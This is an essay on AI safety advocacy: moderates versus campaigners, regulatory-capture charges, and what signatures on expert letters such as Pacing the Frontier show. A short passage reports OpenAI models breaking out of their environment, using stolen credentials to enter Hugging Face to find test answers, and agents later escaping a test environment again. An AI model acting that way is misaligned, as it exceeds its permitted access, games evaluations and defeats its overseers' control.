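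Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that moderates had collectively made serious mistakes. In 2021, he said, well-regarded moderates put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050, and one estimated the risk from AI at only 5%. He thought they were drifting towards views that sounded reasonable to their friends. Others corrected one detail, and he accepted the correction. They also pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs while using moderate methods.

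The exchange shows a limit to Shlegeris's argument, which is that an informed audience corrects only the mistakes it can recognise. Company engineers are very good at telling an outsider that a safety measure would not work on their system, but they are much less likely to correct an assumption they share, particularly if their jobs depend on it. Another commenter wrote that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing something harmful, and that this may be the basic force behind regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain). Shlegeris agrees that contact with companies makes moderates too friendly to them. He works outside the companies and thinks that working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement.

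Not all campaigners fit his description. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, replied that one of the group's recent campaigns was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken. The group had also considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. But the volunteer conceded that it was hard to have a real two-way conversation with people at the leading companies, which is the benefit Shlegeris values most.

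### The case for public pressure

Campaigners reply that knowing the details does not help much if the decision-maker can ignore you. Turner had expert reviewers, access to a senior executive and the support of 250 colleagues, and still lost. Governments can ignore experts too. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the laws contain. The article adds that a network of pro-AI political funds had reported raising more than $75 million. A legislator who knows that only a few researchers care about a bill has little reason to offend donors like these.

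Max Tegmark thinks private influence also hides a disagreement about the goal. He divides people who worry about AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country got there first. Camp B does not want to race. By his account, Camp A tends to support voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts have approved them. Members of both camps signed the CAIS Statement. Tegmark says one aim of the 2025 Superintelligence Statement was to show this difference to politicians, who often ask him only whether he wants to speed AI up or slow it down.

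The two camps help explain who signed which letter, but many people fit neither. A poll on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, received 39 answers. Of these, 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI and 26% wanted a pause now. Another 21% wanted a pause only after some particular event, 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. The poll was tiny and, as a critic noted, did not include the movement's large donors, but about half of those who answered fit neither camp neatly. Shlegeris does not fit either camp, since he can make a company's systems somewhat safer without believing that it should race.

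Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, wants developers to have to show that AI is safe. In her view, campaigners now have to show that it is dangerous. She was overjoyed when polls after the Pause Letter found that most people favoured a pause, because this meant that researchers no longer had to "toil in obscurity" looking for a plan that would work without everyone else's help.

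Others want a coalition that includes people with little interest in superintelligence. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, would recruit parents worried about chatbots, workers who fear for their jobs and neighbours of new data centres. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. McCoy and Sherman see such results as a reason to work with people who have more immediate worries, since campaigners who talk only about extinction will remain few.

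The protesters were few in March 2026, when Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. They wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if all the others did too, a conditional promise of the kind Tegmark had offered to company staff. The best evidence that public pressure works comes from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. This is a useful concession from a critic of popular campaigning, though he thinks PauseAI played a very small part in the result.

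### How confident a campaigner must be

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, attended one of Elmore's protests in September 2023 with a sign that said "Careful Now". In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), he said he could think of little else that he fully endorsed and that would fit on a sign. He also said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

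Elmore answered that a slogan is less detailed than a paper. "Pause AI" doesn't specify how long a pause would last or how it would work, but that doesn't make it false. The audience takes away an even more general message, that AI is dangerous and that people can support a solution that does not involve building it. A campaigner can be sure of that message while being quite unsure about the details.

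By the middle of the conversation, Miles was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing. He still wasn't convinced that *advocating* a pause would make the world better, because politics is so chaotic that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that a pause would be good, and that a campaign has a 60% chance of making a pause more likely and a 40% chance of making it less likely. The campaign then has a 56% chance of pushing in the right direction (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Someone who is fairly confident about the policy can therefore be close to undecided about campaigning for it.

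One of Elmore's co-organisers had the opposite combination of views, and was more confident that campaigning for a pause was good than that a pause itself would be. These views are consistent if a campaign's main effect is to make people take the danger seriously, whether or not a pause follows. The position is still a little uncomfortable, because the public would presumably expect someone holding a "Pause AI" sign to be confident that a pause is a good idea.

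Miles also worried about how campaigning affects campaigners' own thinking. A campaigner might phrase something a certain way because it persuades people, then forget why and believe the distorted version. He compared careful thinking to a semiconductor clean room and politics to mud wrestling, and doubted that anyone could safely move between them. Elmore thought people could, and that others in the field worried too much about contamination. Her own experience partly supports both views. The protest Miles attended called on Meta not to release its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Elmore had thought this message was simple, but people misunderstood it in ways she had not imagined, and some implied on social media that she was racist towards foreign developers. She learned to leave nothing for a hostile reader to twist, which in practice means avoiding nuance.

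Elmore and Miles mostly agreed about researchers' worries over their jobs. Elmore thought the biggest obstacle to advocacy was researchers' belief that it would hurt their prospects, though she did not know whether the belief was true. Miles called this reluctance "straightforward cowardice", but accepted that some people might need to keep their access to the companies. The conversation did not make Miles want to campaign himself, but it did make him want somebody to do it.

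### What a popular movement might damage

Leicht thinks that a badly run movement would be worse than none. He argues that AI safety's two political assets are highly credible experts and existing public support for regulation that nobody organised. Politicians treat spontaneous support as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that donors in the field have paid to create a movement, they may dismiss the genuine support along with it.

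He also expects a movement to get stuck on old demands. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules triggered by a fixed amount of training computation, would already be out of date. A small group of specialists can change its request in a week, but supporters who joined a movement for a particular demand may feel betrayed if it changes. The movement would then drift towards whatever moves crowds, such as jobs, data centres or general hostility to technology companies. McCoy thinks these concerns share one underlying cause, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering too much power. That describes well what the groups have in common politically, but it does not settle what a law should say. For example, a moratorium on new data centres in one state would do little about automated research in another.

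Polarisation worries the campaigners too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that climate change became a partisan issue in America and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs". A broad coalition makes this harder to avoid. Sanders's support brings attention and a large following, but it also makes a pause look like a left-wing cause. Bannon's support can balance that only if both men stay in the coalition.

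When to start protesting is also disputed. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) argues that campaigners should inform the general public first, because small protests now would introduce most people to the issue as a fringe concern. A protest organiser replied in the comments that big protests grow only out of small ones. Another commenter remembered large protests against an internet copyright bill and a German railway station taking off without years of small ones, although someone else pointed out that the railway protesters could draw on a long tradition of environmental activism. The organiser said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, though protests had spread to more cities.

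The more extreme members of a movement can help or harm its moderates. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at the research group Social Change Lab, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but it brought so much attention to home insulation that more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, provided people see the moderates as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts people would see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

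Two incidents support his concern. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman less than three weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's writer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate campaigning have led to little violence against oil executives. One attack is too little evidence to decide between these views, but opponents can still use it against every researcher who has signed a letter.

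Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on child safety. Encode later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which also spoke for one narrow group. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cites a more ambitious precedent, the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while they built popular support. They needed twenty years from 1787 to get a law against the slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself, far longer than many AI researchers think they have.

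## The case that the signatories should not be trusted

Some critics of expert letters focus more on what the signatories gain than on the text. They say that company staff want rules their rivals cannot meet, that warnings advertise the product, that people who were really frightened would stop work, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now. O'Callahan, the Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he agreed with it, thinks some people are determined to find ulterior motives behind any call for AI regulation. He suspects they are partly afraid, because it would be disturbing if the signatories really believed things were this serious. But this is also a claim about motives, and he offers no more evidence for it than the critics do for theirs.

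### When a motive matters

Someone who profits from saying that companies are close to automating AI research may still be right, because whether they are depends on what their models can do. But most readers cannot check the claim and have to take the signatories' word for it, so they need to know whether the signatories would have said the same thing if it were false.

Suppose an engineer with no personal stake would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by eight. An engineer whose bonus depends on raising alarm might warn 80% of the time in either case, so his warning leaves the odds unchanged. A third engineer, who expects her employer to punish her for speaking up, might warn 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not, so her warning multiplies the odds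 by 20.

Testimony deserves less weight when the person giving it stands to gain from it, and more when it goes against their interests. Interests matter less when outsiders can check the claim. They matter more for requests than for factual claims, because someone who describes a danger accurately may still propose the remedy that suits their employer.

### Rules that rivals cannot meet

The economist George Stigler thought that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him. AI is especially prone to such regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, for example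 when officials rely on the only people who understand the systems.

Rules can protect large firms because compliance often costs about the same whatever a firm's size. If testing and legal review cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends all of it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in 2023 that bad-faith actors had co-opted legitimate calls for AI regulation, Fortune (2023) reported. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, describes a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers", named after the two groups that gained from American bans on alcohol. In AI, the firm says, the baptists are idealists who believe they are protecting the public, and the bootleggers are opportunists knowingly protecting their market share. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October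 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

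O'Callahan's assurance that the signatories he knows are sincere does not rebut this charge, because the theory depends on sincere baptists. The rules that companies support would be better evidence. A company would strengthen the charge if it lobbied for rules whose costs it already bears and small rivals cannot afford, or if it opposed any rule that applied only to itself, and would weaken the charge if it backed limits that fell mainly on the largest developers.

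*Pacing the Frontier* proposes no particular rule, so it is unclear which companies would benefit from a slowdown. Newcomers would suffer if governments licensed only established firms, but a cap on the most capable systems could let followers catch up with the leaders. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that the Pause Letter's proposed halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give its competitors, including some whose staff had signed, time to improve.

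Elon Musk's case supports the suspicion that signatories had commercial motives. He signed in March 2023 and had launched his own AI company, xAI, by July. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Critics said that one letter served companies that were behind in AI and the other served companies that were ahead. But almost any limit on AI will benefit somebody, so finding a beneficiary is weak evidence of a plot.

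Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter only after it went live. This is only weak evidence that the companies did not plan the letter, because Anthropic's chief executive was among the signatories at launch.

Signatories without a company to protect are more credible. Geoffrey Hinton was an emeritus professor when he signed the CAIS Statement alongside the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Some critics distrust academics too. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) describes those enjoying an "AI summer" as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That may be true of professors who need company grants or computing power. But such funding would presumably make them less willing to tell the industry to stop, and it is hard to see how it would influence someone who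 has retired.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Gebru and three co-authors objected to such language in March 2023, in a reply published three days after the Pause Letter. All four had worked on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on language models that the letter cited. They accused the letter's authors of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of steering discussion towards "imagined 'powerful digital minds'". They argued that such language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust the output too readily and blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

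This charge would be convincing if company staff were calmer in private than in public, if outsiders could not confirm what the models do, or if warnings brought in business. There is little public evidence of what staff say in private, but an anonymous Anthropic employee described colleagues arguing over whether they had two years or four, which suggests that they are not calm.

Some of the best evidence of the models' abilities came from a company they attacked. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how OpenAI's models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The incident shows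 that people who worry about what the models can do are not just repeating sales material, though it does not show that the models have minds.

Looking dangerous also caused problems for AI companies in 2026. Nolan reports that the Trump administration's export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI pause its model training, according to Axios. Some customers may still be drawn to a model that worries the government, and employees who own shares benefit if investors are impressed. But the 267 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously got no personal publicity from it.

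### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to *Pacing the Frontier* with "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). He already opposed new AI rules. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast Andreessen Horowitz posted the day before the letter appeared, he argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it. His opposition to regulation does not make his point about the letter wrong. The point is unfair to most of the signatories, who can resign but cannot halt a company, but it is a reasonable challenge to Dario Amodei, who runs one.

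The usual reply is that one company stopping alone would not slow the others. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for good, while its rivals carry on. The world then reaches each new level of capability about three months later, and the first company to reach it is one that chose not to stop. An executive could sincerely fear the technology and still think this a bad trade. The calculation changes if rivals respond by slowing down too, which is why Geoffrey Irving thinks a company should stop first. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving in August 2026, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

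The companies' own promises are the best evidence for Sinofsky's side. In his August letter, Senator Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling whenever it outran the company's safety procedures, and 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development at a critical level of risk. As Sanders quoted them, none of these promises depended on what rivals did. A company could also do more for safety without stopping development. OpenAI, for example, could assign more people to aligning and controlling AI systems that improve themselves without anyone's permission. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation said that, as far as they knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI worked on this.

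OpenAI temporarily paused training after the July breach and again in September, when its agents escaped a test environment for a second time, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This shows that a frightened company can pause training on its own for a short time, but it is little evidence of whether rivals would join an open-ended halt.

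The companies may also face legal trouble if they slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July employees' letter, including its phrase about competitive pressure, as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

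A collective slowdown could be profitable, because companies would spend less on training new models and could sell the existing ones for longer. But the plaintiffs have to show that the four companies made an agreement, and executives can say similar things in public on the same day without having made one. Amodei had also acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which a member of a secret cartel would be unlikely to do. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

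The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. The signatories of the July letter did something similar when they asked the US government to support an international effort. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the signatories' alarm, and said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. On this view, companies should not decide among themselves how fast AI develops.

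### Whether extinction talk hides present harms

Gebru and colleagues also complained that the Pause Letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing. They named worker exploitation, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought its talk of digital minds overshadowed these. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

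*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim about public attention, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

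If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences, with p-values in brackets. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. A value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
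|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six estimates is negative. It narrowly misses significance, but the effect did not reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. A rough calculation from Study 3's unadjusted p-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The participants also thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

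The experiments tested the effect of reading five news items in one sitting, not years of headlines, and did not measure what officials or funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the results count against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leave open the warnings' effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Supporting that version of the charge would require evidence that the warnings caused money or official time to move from present harms to extinction risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that campaigners on the two kinds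 of risk have often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms, because extinction ranks low among the public's worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the most effective story started with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to catastrophe.

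### Two letters in one week

Critics of extinction warnings have interests too. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, organised a letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'" that more than 1,370 people signed (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*). BCS's chief executive wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build and manage AI, which would presumably benefit a professional body.

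Two letters from July 2026 offer a better test, because companies with different businesses had to respond to both within a few days. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which defends AI models that anyone can download and run. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few providers weakens competition. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August. The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July.

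| Company | Relevant business | Open-weights letter | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to many AI developers | Signed at launch | No reported endorsement |
| Meta | Competes with the leading laboratories | Signed at launch | Chief scientist and other staff signed |
| Google | Sells mostly closed models | Joined within days | Staff signed |
| OpenAI | Sells mostly closed models | Joined within days | Company endorsed it |
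| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Did not sign | Company endorsed it |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted Anthropic's absence. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Distillation helps rivals copy what Anthropic sells, so Anthropic's position on both letters fits its commercial interest. The capture charge is therefore more plausible for Anthropic than for the others, although its stated fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons would lead it to much the same position.

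OpenAI is harder to explain in this way because it supported both letters. One letter is about who can hold and inspect models and the other is about how fast the most advanced development should go, though The Next Web described them as opposite cases. They do conflict in one respect, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which would make a later slowdown harder to enforce.

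Large companies also lobby against rules. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Mark Zuckerberg complained in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the discourse from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he argued that safety comes from a balance of power and that the important question about superintelligence is who will have access to it. Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. Readers therefore have as much reason to discount Zuckerberg's reassurance as Amodei's warning.

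Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same day. Zhao may have had personal reasons unknown outside Meta, but is unlikely to have signed to please the chief executive. Employers' interests are therefore a weaker reason to discount the signatures from Meta than those from Anthropic.

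## What a signature shows about what experts believe

Even a sincere signatory may hold a much weaker or stronger view than the one in the letter. Campaigners and journalists use letters to show that experts hold a view, that many do, or that the view is right. A list of names is much better evidence that some experts hold a view than that most do or that they are right.

### Why people signed the Pause Letter

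In *Why They're Worried*, a course project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories of the Pause Letter what they thought. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

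Some experts signed the letter because of what they thought it would do. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to draw regulators' attention to the risks, since he expected a thousand signatures alone to make no difference. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected it to have an impact because of who else had signed.

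When the students asked the contributors what worried them about AI, most talked about more immediate problems, such as misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, a software engineer, who thought even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. All the contributors thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market.

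These answers count against reading every letter as the minimum that its signatories accept. That reading suits a one-sentence text like the CAIS Statement, because someone who rejects the sentence has nothing left to sign. The Pause Letter combined a description of the danger with a demand for a halt and seven further proposals, and people judged it as a whole. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, signed because on average it matched what he believed. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said. A signature on a long letter is therefore weak evidence that the signatory accepts any particular sentence in it.

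The study cannot show how common such disagreement was. Struckman and Kupiec admit to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias", and only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied. Signatories with complicated views may have been more willing to talk than those who simply agreed. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter came out, so some people may have been distancing themselves from a text that had attracted a lot of criticism. The early signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, may not resemble the thousands who signed later. But the study does show that well-qualified people signed while rejecting much of the text, so a signature alone is not reliable evidence that the signer agreed with it.

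### What the employees wrote in 2026

Signatories of the July 2026 letter could add a public comment explaining their views. The copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 comments. The table orders some of the comments by how much worry they express about the current pace, from most to least.

| View | Signatory | Comment in brief |
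|---|---|---|
| The world may soon need a ban | Micah Carroll, OpenAI | A coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban may become urgent in the near future |
| A slowdown is needed soon | David Clyde, OpenAI | Afraid of every path that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| More time will be needed eventually | Ethan Perez, Anthropic | Safety teams will at some point meet problems that take longer to solve |
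| The option is worth having | Dawn Song, Meta | Deliberate pacing may never be necessary, but nobody can invent it safely in a crisis |
| Slow down only if competitors do | Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while others advance |
| Redirect the effort | Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Slowing down means moving more work into safety, not doing less research |
| Pacing may backfire | Danny Sawyer, Google | It could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be planned |
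| The pace is not yet dangerous | Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years |

Among the commenters, only Carroll mentions a ban, and only Hadfield says the current pace is not yet dangerous. By a rough count, ten think AI development is already too fast or want the world to slow it down soon. Most of the others want the option of slowing down, or write about competition and oversight without saying how fast development should go.

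The commenters disagree about more than speed. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China, which he thinks is willing to cooperate on safety. Alex Zhao of OpenAI sees an arms race with China as a much bigger threat than rivalry between American companies. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted, because he firmly opposes regulatory capture.

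Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori both signed in July without leaving a comment. Coxon later resigned over the race to superintelligence and Liguori over military contracts, but nobody could have told from their signatures how much their reasons for concern differed.

None of the 70 commenters rejects the letter's main request in the way that Vardi and Baeza-Yates rejected much of the Pause Letter. This is partly because the 2026 text is shorter and its request is milder. The two kinds of evidence also differ, because a signatory is much more likely to admit in an interview that they disagree with almost every line than to do so in a comment on the organisers' own website, next to their name and employer.

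The people who commented are not typical of those who signed. They make up only 6% of the list, and just five of them were anonymous. Meta's staff contributed about 5% of signatures but 20% of comments, while Anthropic's staff contributed 47% of signatures and 31% of comments. The comments therefore give a good idea of the range of opinion among signatories, but not of how common each opinion is.

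### How many of their colleagues agreed

To find out how widespread support was, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of its staff shown on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes Trask's figures from the evening of 28 July.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
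| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn relies on people's own profiles, so it can include contractors and former staff, and it misses staff without a profile. The Google figure is the least reliable. Anyone at Google could sign, and one signatory was a security chief in its cloud business, but the workforce figure of about 10,000 can only be DeepMind's. As a share of the nearly 200,000 people who work for Google's parent company, the signatories would be about 0.1%. Trask left out Meta.

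His signature counts may also be slightly too high, because he got them by searching the letter's website for each company's name, and some entries and comments repeat the name. The copy of the list from the same day has 8 to 20 fewer signatories for each company, although people who signed during the evening could also explain the difference.

Even perfect figures would not show how many employees agreed with the letter. The share who sign depends on how many people heard about it in time, how many of them agreed, and how many of those were willing to sign. Suppose half the staff heard about it. Then 4% of staff would sign if 80% of those who heard agreed and 10% of those who agreed signed (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1), but also if only 10% agreed and 80% of them signed. Trask's overall figure is therefore consistent with both very high and very low support.

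People who did not sign the letter may still have agreed with it. They may have been on holiday, feared for their jobs, or refused to sign petitions on principle. Differences between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. More people at Anthropic may have agreed, but the letter may also have circulated more widely there, or staff may have felt safer signing something their chief executive had signed. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and thinks the effort to collect signatures focused on senior staff. If so, the high rate among leaders partly reflects who was asked to sign.

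A very high signing rate is more informative. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so fewer than 10% can have refused to sign. But some probably signed because nearly everyone around them had.

### When more names make a claim more likely

Even if all 1,134 signatories believe that AI development could accelerate beyond human control, their number may not make the claim more likely to be true. That depends on how they came to believe it.

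The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) how someone who knows little about a subject can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them. But he thought that only counting the experts on each side could mislead, because a guru's devoted followers will agree with him whether he is right or wrong.

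According to Goldman, a second expert who has heard the first can still add evidence by agreeing, as long as the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ben checks a colleague's claims and accepts 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. His agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). The agreement of a follower who accepts everything she says leaves the odds unchanged. People who work together can therefore add to the evidence, provided that they would have objected to at least some false claims.

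A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everybody makes the same mistake. The variance of their average is

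σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the experts were independent, the variance of the average of m estimates would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as accurate as the real group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

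Even a correlation as small as 0.1 between experts' errors makes a thousand experts worth only about ten independent ones. The first ten are worth about five, so the other 990 add fewer than five. The total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 10 however many people join. An expert from a different background, whose errors have less in common with everyone else's, can add more than hundreds of further colleagues would.

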